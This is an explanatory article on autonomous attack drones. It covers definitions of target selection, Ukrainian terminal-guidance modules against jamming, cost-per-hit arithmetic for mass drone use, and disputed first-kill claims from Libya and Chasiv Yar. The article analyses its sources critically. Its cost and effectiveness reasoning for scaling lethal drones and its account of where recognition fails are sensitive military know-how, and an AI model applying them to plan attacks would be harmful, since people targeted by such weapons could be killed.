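# Autonomous attack drones in use, and what they cost at scale beside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

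## What an autonomous attack drone is and how to compare its cost

An autonomous attack drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries an explosive and, once a person has launched it, can find and strike a target without anyone approving the strike. It is one kind of autonomous weapon system, a class that also includes some naval guns and, by some definitions, landmines. Many attack drones still have a pilot. The typical piloted attack drone in the war between Russia and Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which is small and cheap. The pilot steers it through its camera, and the strike usually destroys it. A one-way attack drone is any drone, short-range or long-range, that carries an explosive and destroys itself on its target. If it can circle over an area until a target appears, it is also a loitering munition.

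Software on a drone can now do part of the pilot's job, using chips cheap enough to lose with the drone. This has led people to argue about how much of the decision to kill must be left to a person. They also argue about scale, because a weapon that needs neither a pilot nor an expensive missile might let a small state or an armed group do harm that used to require nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. People in both arguments use "autonomous" and "cheap" to mean several different things, and some of their disagreement comes from not saying which they mean.

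### The steps of a strike

Armed forces plan attacks in a cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals, staff draw up targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, so people have usually made several of the decisions that lead to a death before the drone takes off.

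An attack mission has five steps: navigating to the area, finding an object there, identifying it, choosing it as the target, and attacking it. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone does all five. A machine can take over any one of them while people do the rest, and Ukrainian firms build their products that way. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers about this. Its paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes separate modules, which fit many kinds of drone, for navigation, target recognition (software that finds and classifies objects in the camera image) and the final approach.

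Whether a drone is autonomous depends on which step of its operation is meant. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) called the word "autonomous" meaningless unless it refers to a specific task. They noted that a mine and a toaster both work without a person once they are set, and that they differ in risk because of the tasks they perform.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took the same approach in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which catalogued 381 military systems with some autonomous function. Most of the autonomous functions were for movement, but 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 50 only helped an operator who kept the decision to fire, and 49 could attack with no operator directly involved. For another 31, SIPRI could not tell from open sources whether the system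 could fire by itself, a difficulty outsiders also have with drones in combat.

### Where the definition draws its line

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the outline and heat signature of a type of military vehicle. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, defines the profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force.

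None of this requires artificial intelligence. Even a mine has a very crude target profile, since enough weight in the right place sets it off. The ICRC does not accept that an autonomous weapon makes a "decision", because a person always decides to launch it. But that person "cannot determine in advance" who or what it will strike (ICRC, 2026).

Whether a drone is autonomous therefore depends on whether a person or the machine chooses the target. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, so it does not by itself make the drone autonomous. The ICRC says the same of "locking on" to a predefined target, and the US Department of Defense's directive on the subject, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classes this sort of weapon as semi-autonomous. The person's choice has to be specific. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks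 counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. Similarly, a pilot who marks one truck for the software to fly the drone into has selected the target, but if the instruction amounts to "any truck on this road", the machine selects it.

Homing weapons, in use since the Second World War, do not cross this line because a person still chooses the target. Scharre and Horowitz describe the German Wren torpedo, which ran straight for 400 metres and then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found the ship and aimed at it, and the torpedo corrected their aim.

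The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw in practice. Some homing weapons lock on only after launch, and the directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. If the crew releases the same weapon earlier or lets it search for longer, it begins to select targets itself. Broken radio links raise a similar problem. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) uses the phrase "last mile targeting" both for weapons with only limited autonomy and for ones that have lost contact with their operators. If a drone loses the marked truck behind some trees and the software fixes on another truck, no person chose the second truck. The hardware is identical in both cases, so the wreckage may not show whether a given strike was autonomous.

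### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes a person's control over each strike. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve the strike. With a human *on* the loop, the machine proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody approves the strike or can stop it.

*The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, an article in the American science magazine Undark, gives an example of a human in the loop. DroneHunter, made by the Utah company Fortem, catches other drones in a net. Radar detects the intruder, a person authorises the hunt, and software conducts the chase and capture. Fortem's co-founder told the magazine that customers "without exception" want that person there.

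The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on warships, is an example of a weapon with a human on the loop, because a crew member watches it and can break off an attack. According to the US Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft, then assesses whether it has destroyed them.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the usual example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it detects one. The people who launch it know it will attack radars, but not which ones. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found no other loitering munition in service that worked this way.

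| Weapon | Navigate | Find | Identify | Choose | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | person | person | person | person | person |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | person | person | person | person | machine |
| DroneHunter | machine | machine | machine | person | machine |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | stays on its ship | machine | machine | machine, with a supervisor | machine |
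| Harpy | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine |

The loop terms mislead in two ways. First, they concern who selects the target more than whether anyone can recall the weapon. Many homing missiles cannot be recalled after launch, yet they count as in-the-loop weapons because a person picked the target. Second, a human on the loop may have little chance to intervene. The British Rapier air-defence system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to SIPRI. Scharre and Horowitz concede that at such speeds a supervisor may be unable to prevent the first mistaken shot, only later ones.

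### What changes when the weapon moves

Weapons that fire without an operator are old. Armies first used landmines widely in the American Civil War. American engineers built the first automatic air-defence system during the Second World War, and by 2017 SIPRI had counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. Scharre and Horowitz concluded that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons must be wrong, because it misses what people fear about future ones. The ICRC's definition does cover existing weapons, including mines and ships' guns. The wide definition seems better for law, since simple weapons such as mines kill people just as complex ones do. But under that definition, calling something "the first autonomous weapon to kill someone" means little without specifying the type of weapon and target.

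The older machines work tolerably well because their task is narrow. The Phalanx computer checks whether an object is approaching, is on course to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within a set range. Very few harmless objects fly at a warship that fast, and operators load the flight paths of civilian aircraft to reduce the remaining risk. How well these systems work also depends heavily on where they are used. The Centurion, a land-based relative of the gun, engages only projectiles in the air, while the naval version can also fire on small boats. SIPRI attributed this difference mainly to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land.

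Armed forces have mostly kept to such conditions. The ICRC reports that they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. Many of the weapons are fixed in place. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led states to write treaties against them.

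A drone that searches for vehicles or people operates without several of these conditions. It goes where the targets are, and civilians are often there too. The number of people and things that might fit its target profile grows with the area it covers and the time it spends there, whereas a mine stays where someone put it. Identification is also much harder. Recognition software of the 2010s picked out tanks by shape and height, and its false alarms rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Robotic sentry guns could identify a target as human but could not determine whether the person was a soldier. The only system SIPRI knew of that could recognize any sign of surrender was a South Korean sentry robot, which could detect raised arms.

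Some of that is out of date. In 2017 machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. Small trained models now run on cheap chips aboard Ukrainian drones, and telling a tank from a tractor is no longer the main obstacle. Legal judgement remains an obstacle. Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and to take precautions. A target profile can crudely meet the first requirement by ignoring whatever does not match it, but better vehicle recognition does not help a drone weigh the harm to people near the vehicle.

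A drone that identifies a target and attacks it without human approval will also attack when the identification is wrong. Blanchard and Bruun contrast this with software that recommends targets to a person, where a false identification kills only if somebody acts on it. Human review gives only limited protection, since people can slip into approving whatever the software recommends.

### Swarms, mass launches and mass destruction

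A swarm, properly speaking, is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that when one goes down, for instance, the others can divide up its task. Journalists often use the word for any large group of drones. In a mass launch, many drones fly at once, but each has its own pilot or its own programmed destination. CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine was at the stage of small experiments and judged that true swarms, with drones that communicate and adapt together, did not yet exist there.

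Autonomous drones can attack in large numbers without communicating with each other. With piloted drones, a hundred simultaneous attacks take about a hundred pilots. If each drone can select its own target, the number of pilots is no longer the limit. Coordination would make a mass attack more efficient, because it would keep several drones from being wasted on the same target.

Whether large numbers of drones could amount to "mass destruction" depends first on the term's formal definition. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) traces it to 1948, when the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments said that the term should cover atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons. Drones with ordinary explosives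 are not on the list, so they could qualify only as future weapons of comparable effect. How destructive they would have to be is open to argument, because one chemical shell does far less damage than one atomic bomb.

"Weapon of mass effect" is a wider term that covers any weapon that can kill or injure very many people, whatever its technology. We can use it to ask how much harm a thousand drones could do, without first deciding whether they belong in the same legal category as nerve gas.

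### Three measures of cost

"Cheap", like "autonomous", needs a definition. The cost of starting a programme is what a state or group must spend on factories, research, special materials and trained people before it has its first usable weapon. The price of one more weapon is what the next one costs after that. A weapon can be expensive on one measure and cheap on the other, so comparisons between drones and nuclear weapons are misleading when they set the price of a single drone against the budget of a whole nuclear programme.

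The third measure, cost per hit, is the price of one weapon divided by the share of weapons that hit. For illustration, a $500 drone might hit one time in five, and the same drone with a $300 guidance module four times in five.

$500 ÷ 0.20 = $2,500 per hit; $800 ÷ 0.80 = $1,000 per hit.

The drone with the module costs more to buy but much less per hit. Because the module quadruples the hit rate, the drone would keep this advantage at any price below $2,000, four times the price of the drone without it. The hit rates in the example are the upper ends of the ranges that CSIS reports from Ukraine, 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. CSIS also reports that the number of drones needed per target fell from eight or nine to one or two. Eight or nine drones per target implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent, so the two sets of figures are at least consistent.

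If *F* is the cost of starting the programme, *c* the price of one more weapon and *p* the hit rate, then *H* hits cost about *F* + *H* × *c*/*p*. *F* is most of the cost when *H* is small, but for thousands of hits with a weapon that is easy to make, nearly all the money goes on the weapons themselves. A better hit rate then saves more than a cheaper motor.

Cost per hit excludes pilots' wages and the reconnaissance that found the target, and it changes whenever the enemy's defences improve. The Ukrainian rates also allow for some inaccuracy, since CSIS notes that the forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point. Most importantly, hits vary in how much harm they do. One drone may wreck a truck or kill one person, while a single nuclear warhead can destroy a city, so comparing them also requires an estimate of how many people each hit would kill or injure.

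## Ukraine's guidance modules, which let a drone fly its last stretch alone

Most piloted FPV drones fail to hit their targets. Frontline operators told CSIS that only 10 to 15 percent of missions with small, cheap drones succeed, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 percent. According to pilots in *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies*, about one FPV in five hits its target. Some miss because the pilot is inexperienced, and many others because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often on the final approach. Ukrainian firms now sell a small camera and computer that can fly the drone through that final approach without the link.

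### Why the link breaks

An FPV pilot depends on two radio signals, video from the drone and commands to it. A jammer blocks one or both by filling their frequencies with noise. Some Russian jammers are large installations that cover wide areas. Others are portable and protect only the few hundred metres around something valuable, so the pilot loses control just as the drone is about to strike. Ukraine's own jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes an essay by Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served six months with an FPV team. He started out excited and ended "a bit disillusioned", and one of his complaints was how easily jamming defeats ordinary FPV drones.

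Distance and delay also cause misses. Hills and buildings block radio waves, so a drone can lose contact as it descends towards a distant target. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at the truck on the screen is aiming that far behind its actual position.

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming because the pilot controls them through a thin cable that unreels behind them. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who studied Ukraine's drone makers, described this as a much simpler solution than AI. Manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, and the cable transmits a better picture than radio can, but the heavy reel reduces how much the drone can carry. Because the cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, jamming alone did not force Ukraine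 to hand the final approach to software. A guidance module is lighter than the reel, usually smaller than a bar of soap, and fits drones that the factories already make.

### How the module completes the attack

A pilot using a guidance module still launches the drone, flies it to the area and looks for a target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of one such module, Underdog, made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot moved a square cursor over a black SUV on his screen and selected "pixel lock", and cross-hairs settled on the vehicle. He took his hands off the controller and the drone dived at the moving car by itself, until he took back control just short of the windscreen and steered it away. The driver spent the next half hour trying to shake the drone off and could not. The newspaper noted that conditions were easy, with daylight, low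 speeds, a clear view and no other traffic.

During such a dive, the module made by another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, uses one algorithm to follow the target from frame to frame and another to fly the drone, while a separate neural network keeps updating the target's outline. If the target drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left to follow it. None of this needs a radio signal, because the camera, the computer and the motors are all on the drone.

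The simplest trackers follow a patch of the image, which Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares to a good camera keeping its focus on a moving subject. These trackers can lose a truck when it drives into shadow or behind trees, because it then looks different. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the newspaper that his software keeps track of the truck by recognising it as an object. The distance drones can fly alone has also grown. Underdog's early versions managed 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could lock on from 2,000. The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis, flies the last 500 metres itself, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

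Expensive missiles have steered themselves onto targets since the 1970s, so only the low price is new. The pilot still chooses the target. During the dive, while the link holds, the pilot can correct the drone's course or call off the attack, as NORDA's test pilot did each time. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can do either, and armies buy the module for that situation.

### The evidence for a higher hit rate

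Bondar's study, which CSIS published in March 2025, is the main source of numbers on these modules. The rise in hit rates already mentioned, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent with autonomous navigation, comes from her interviews with officials and manufacturers. She also found that the range at which recognition software could pick out targets had grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Soldiers learned the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying had taken extensive practice.

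Azhnyuk gave the Kyiv Independent a very similar figure, which he called preliminary. He said the share of drones that hit their targets rose from 20 to 80 percent in one brigade that used his products.

Makers and users supplied all of these numbers. None comes from a controlled trial, in which the same pilots would attack similar targets with and without the module. CSIS notes that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on the hit rates, so the rates are probably not one firm's exaggeration. But Azhnyuk was among Bondar's interviewees, and his brigade may be part of the same evidence. The units that received modules early may also have been better than others, or may have saved the modules for suitable targets, such as vehicles in the open.

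It is also unclear whether the interviewees were giving rates per drone launched or per lock-on. A rate per lock-on will be higher because it leaves out drones that broke down or lost their link on the way. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent but not one of 10 or 15 percent.

Technicians who spoke to the New York Times described AI-enhanced weapons as brittle, limited in function and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This seems to contradict the CSIS figures, but both accounts could be right. A skilled pilot with a clear picture can aim for a tank's weak point, while the modules in Bondar's study got the drone to the tank but could not guarantee a hit on a chosen part of it. When jamming cuts the picture, the module can still guide the drone, but the pilot's skill no longer helps. If this explanation is right, the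 modules should help most when ordinary pilots face heavy jamming and only a little when experts have a good link, a difference that a single average would hide.

Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business," she told the Kyiv Independent. A large improvement is still plausible because the module removes a known cause of failure, but nobody has measured it well enough to establish the 75 percent figure.

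### What a hit costs

Bondar put the average cost of an FPV drone at $200 to $1,000. Take a drone that costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time:

$500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300 per hit.

At a hit rate of 75 percent, the drones alone cost about $670 per hit ($500 ÷ 0.75). Each hit also uses an average of 1.33 modules (1 ÷ 0.75), because the drones that miss carry them too. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent puts it at roughly $70. At $70, the modules add about $93 per hit, for a total of about $760. Even at the $300 used in the earlier illustration, the total would be only about $1,070.

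Since the 75 percent is uncertain, it helps to see how the result changes with other hit rates.

| $500 drone | Price with any module | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module, typical pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,330 |
| No module, best pilots | $500 | 50% | $1,000 |
| $70 module, rate from the interviews | $570 | 75% | $760 |
| $70 module, if the rate only doubles | $570 | 30% | $1,900 |

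The module adds 14 percent to the price of the drone, so it pays for itself if the hit rate rises by more than 14 percent, from 15 percent to just over 17. An army could therefore think the module worth buying even if it doubts the makers' figures. The case is weaker for the best pilots, because someone who already hits half the time would have to hit more than 57 percent of the time before the module saved any money.

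These sums leave out the work of fitting the module. Some drones need a digital camera in place of an analogue one, and ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, takes between several weeks and a month to adapt its kit to a new type of drone. The sums also leave out the reduced need for expert pilots, which may matter more to Ukraine than money because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. If a recruit can learn the system in a day, the number of attacks depends much less on the supply of expert pilots.

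### Why a small model is enough

A $70 module can do this work because the pilot has already done the hardest part, choosing the target. The software only has to find the same object in the next frame and keep flying towards it. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, machine-learning models are easier to put on drones when their task is specific and predictable, such as locking onto a target, because such tasks need little processing power or memory. Azhnyuk told NPR that his software is very different from the AI that runs in data centres. It has to run on the drone itself, since a drone that has lost its link cannot reach a data centre.

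The training data can be small for the same reason. The Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence first trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. That footage became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and the front settled, so the team turned to drone video. It found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for everything. The team labelled its images by common rules and built a large shared dataset. Vetted companies can train on the part that matches their own drone's camera and altitude. The team kept a separate set of images for testing, including tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

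Small models are also quick to retrain, which is necessary because they learn from a narrow set of examples and become less reliable when the season, terrain or enemy camouflage differs from what those examples showed.

### Where recognition fails

Bad weather is a problem even for drones with good software. At a demonstration in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred the camera of the D4, a cheap attack drone. The drone wandered off course for about 20 minutes before finding its target, a parked car in a training field, while the operators left it alone to see whether it would recover. Fog, snow and darkness also make both ordinary and infrared cameras less effective.

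A cluttered background also makes targets harder to recognise. The defence publisher Janes watched an evaluation of the Bumblebee V2, a drone that intercepts other drones. An operator said the software had trouble finding a target against trees and did better against blue sky. In a handful of cases the interceptor flew close to its target and missed before hitting it. An officer at the evaluation said the software had improved significantly over nine weeks, partly because of soldiers' feedback.

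Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns as decoys. CSIS says recognition software exposes decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the software's most pressing problems. Both claims are probably true at different times, depending on whether the training data includes the latest decoys.

The most serious limit is in telling people apart. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". She partly blamed the data, because most of Ukraine's huge stock of footage comes from cheap analogue cameras.

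Better cameras would help only to a limited extent, because software can identify a minivan correctly without detecting who is inside. The ZIR kit recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery, and CSIS lists all of them as types of target. An army has reason to want this, since soldiers travel in ordinary vehicles. But the pilot has to judge who is inside before locking on. If a family walks up to the vehicle after the link is lost, the drone will continue its attack.

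### The Bumblebee in combat

The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy, has its guidance built in rather than added as a module. Perennial Autonomy is a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its earlier names include Project Eagle and Swift Beat.

The New York Times describes a Bumblebee strike near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A Russian drone team appeared to have moved into abandoned warehouses there. A Ukrainian pilot had attacked twice with ordinary drones, but jamming stopped both. A different crew, from the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, then tried with a Bumblebee. The pilot and navigator picked out one building, checked it against a digital map and locked on. The drone lost its connection on the way down but still hit the wall, as video from another drone showed. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone.

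The technology worked here as its makers say it does, against real jamming and on a target where ordinary drones had failed, but the comparison covers only three flights by two crews. Evidence from more flights comes mainly from the seller's pamphlet. According to the pamphlet, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that it also gives a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent. Pilots told the New York Times that they had flown thousands more missions since. The seller's hit rate matches Bondar's figures.

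In a technical report based on a damaged Bumblebee, Russian intelligence officers rated its chips and motherboard as equal to those of the world's leading manufacturers. They noted the faults of a prototype but predicted that the technology would prove effective. They had no reason to flatter the drone, so their report is good evidence about its design, though not about how often it hits its target. Electronics of that quality probably cost far more than a $70 module, so the Bumblebee's record doesn't necessarily apply to the cheap kits.

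Besides holding a lock, the Bumblebee's software highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles on the screen before the pilot has noticed them, according to the pamphlet. Members of the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that the drone could pick out a specific target from a database, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot, according to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

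### From 10,000 drones to daily use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's caution that she could confirm only this number and that the real total might be much higher. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules. According to the New York Times, drones with some autonomous functions were by then in combat every day, but drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most of the wounds.

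It is less clear how far the modules have spread since then. In September 2025 The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, announced mass production of drones with terminal guidance already fitted. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Azhnyuk expected most frontline drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, that is, by June 2026. In late October 2026 NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis, but gave no share for the whole fleet, so his forecast remains unconfirmed. Guidance has spread to other types of drone. Trench Art described autonomous drones, including the Hornet, as "pummeling" Russian supply lines in July 2026. The Hornet is a loitering munition from the Bumblebee's maker and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A source told Janes that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

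In early 2025 Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield, and people still made the decisions to attack. At the end of that year the New York Times still knew of no drone that automated every step of a mission, although some could identify a target on their own at the end of a flight. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called what existed "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles individual tasks such as tracking and terminal guidance. That still describes the cheap modules, whose pilots choose the target, but no longer every drone in the war. According to LB.ua, analysis of the wreckage showed that the Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had chosen its own target.

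## Libya in 2020 and Chasiv Yar in 2024, the early claims of killing without an operator

Before the Zaporizhzhia strike, journalists had twice reported the first killing by a drone that picked its own victim. In 2021 they placed it in Libya, and in June 2026 they placed it near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar. Each story comes from a few sentences in a single source, and several retellings are more definite than the original.

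### Two sentences in a UN report

In spring 2020 Libya's UN-backed government drove the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli, with the help of Turkish advisers, air defences and drones. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) says that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", together with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives at its target and explodes. According to the report, the programming of these weapons let them attack with no data link to an operator, which it calls a true "fire, forget and find" capability. A "fire and forget" missile needs no help after launch, so "find" suggests that the drone could also look for a target by itself.

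The "or" in the Panel's wording means that a remotely piloted aircraft could have hit any particular convoy. Even a drone that did not require a link may have had one, with a pilot watching. The Panel gave no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack and did not say which mode the crews used.

The report also did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The "significant casualties" mentioned in its next paragraph were losses of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which suffered them "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", a phrase that can only describe equipment. Some readers took the casualties to be his soldiers.

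The Panel also gave no specific source for the claim of autonomy. One footnote covers its whole account of how the fighting changed, listing confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the Panel's own work and social media commentary. The Panel documented findings elsewhere in more detail. To show that the cargo ship Bana had secretly carried arms to Tripoli, it printed the ship's tracking data, a fuel receipt from the port and photographs by the crew. The difference is probably because the Panel's job was to record breaches of the arms embargo. Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 was a breach whether or not the drone could pick its own targets, so the Panel had little reason to establish how it was used.

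According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the United Nations would not comment on the report, which independent experts had written. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported STM's denial, which is hard to reconcile with the company's marketing. STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to moving or stationary targets, such as vehicles and people. The denial and the marketing could both be true if a person picks the target and the software only follows it. In that case, the Kargu-2 has terminal guidance and the Panel was wrong to call it autonomous. But STM also had a motive to play down the drone's autonomy once a UN document had linked it to killer robots.

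### How analysts read the report

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the Panel seemed to imply they had. It quoted Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, as writing that such deaths would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons".

Kallenborn and Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, then disagreed in an article by James Vincent for The Verge. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints much of it. Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that machine learning had selected the targets. McDonald accepted that an army could use the Kargu-2 that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same battle, which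 makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon. McDonald's reading fits the text better, because Kallenborn's inference depends on how the crews used the drone, and the Panel described only what it could do.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes a much stronger claim in *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here*. It says that the strike had no known human in the loop, and that someone recovered one of the Kargu-2s used in the attack and found that it could target people by facial recognition. The Panel mentions neither the recovery nor facial recognition in its account of the fighting, and a recovered drone would show only what it was able to do.

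The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), considered the argument over a first death misguided. He asked instead whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians and avoid attacking soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. The Panel had described attacks on retreating troops, some of whom may have been wounded or surrendering. Nasu doubted that image processing could recognise an unconscious man or one with internal injuries. If a crew did send the Kargu-2 after retreating soldiers in an autonomous mode, these problems arose whether or not it killed any of them.

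### The Harpy got there first

Even if the Kargu-2 did select its own targets in Libya, it was not the first drone to do so. The Israeli company IAI developed the radar-hunting Harpy in the 1980s and calls it "an autonomous weapon". The Harpy can stay over an area for up to nine hours, which it needs to do because air-defence crews often switch off their radars to avoid such attacks.

In the same UN report, the Panel's table of arms that reached the government side lists a Harpy on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before its entry for the Kargu-2. Hardly anyone noticed the Harpy entry, though the Harpy clearly meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and the Kargu-2 only might.

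People react differently to the Harpy and the Kargu-2 because the two detect targets differently. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, which are distinctive, and almost nothing in civilian life resembles an air-defence radar. Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street is not carrying one in a backpack. The Kargu-2's camera software identifies targets by appearance, so it could mistake the child for a soldier. Kallenborn called such systems brittle and cited a study in which changing one pixel changed how the software identified an image. Nasu makes a similar distinction between the Harpy, which attacks equipment, and the Kargu-2, which STM built for use against people.

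A radar usually has a crew, so a Harpy that hits one may well kill somebody no operator picked out. Any death in Libya was therefore probably not the first caused by an autonomous weapon. If anything was new there, it would be a drone recognising a person or vehicle by its appearance and attacking without anyone's approval, which is what the Chasiv Yar account describes.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

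The British magazine New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* on 10 June 2026. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He described a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where Ukrainian and Russian forces were fighting.

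Ukrainian troops launched ten quadcopters towards the front. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the drones flew a programmed 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video, so no pilot could watch or intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy presented the operation as a one-off.

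As he described it, the software was supposed to attack whatever it found in the area, so it did not have to tell a Russian from a Ukrainian or a soldier from a civilian. The people who drew the boundary had decided in advance that everyone inside it could be attacked, much as soldiers do when they lay a minefield. Small models could already find vehicles and people in a camera image in 2024, so everything he described was technically possible.

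If each dead soldier and the truck took one drone, only about three of the ten hit something. That would be higher than the 10 to 15 percent that frontline operators reported to CSIS for small piloted drones, but ten drones are too few to compare the rates usefully. Nobody has explained what happened to the other seven. They may have found nothing, crashed, or hit targets that others had already destroyed. Since no one was watching, the people who launched them may not know either, so "everything will be dead" is better read as a statement of what they intended.

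Tom's Hardware reports one academic's conclusion that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily better. That is possible, but there are other reasons not to repeat the test. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) says such an attack needs careful planning, since the drones might otherwise hit civilians or the army's own troops.

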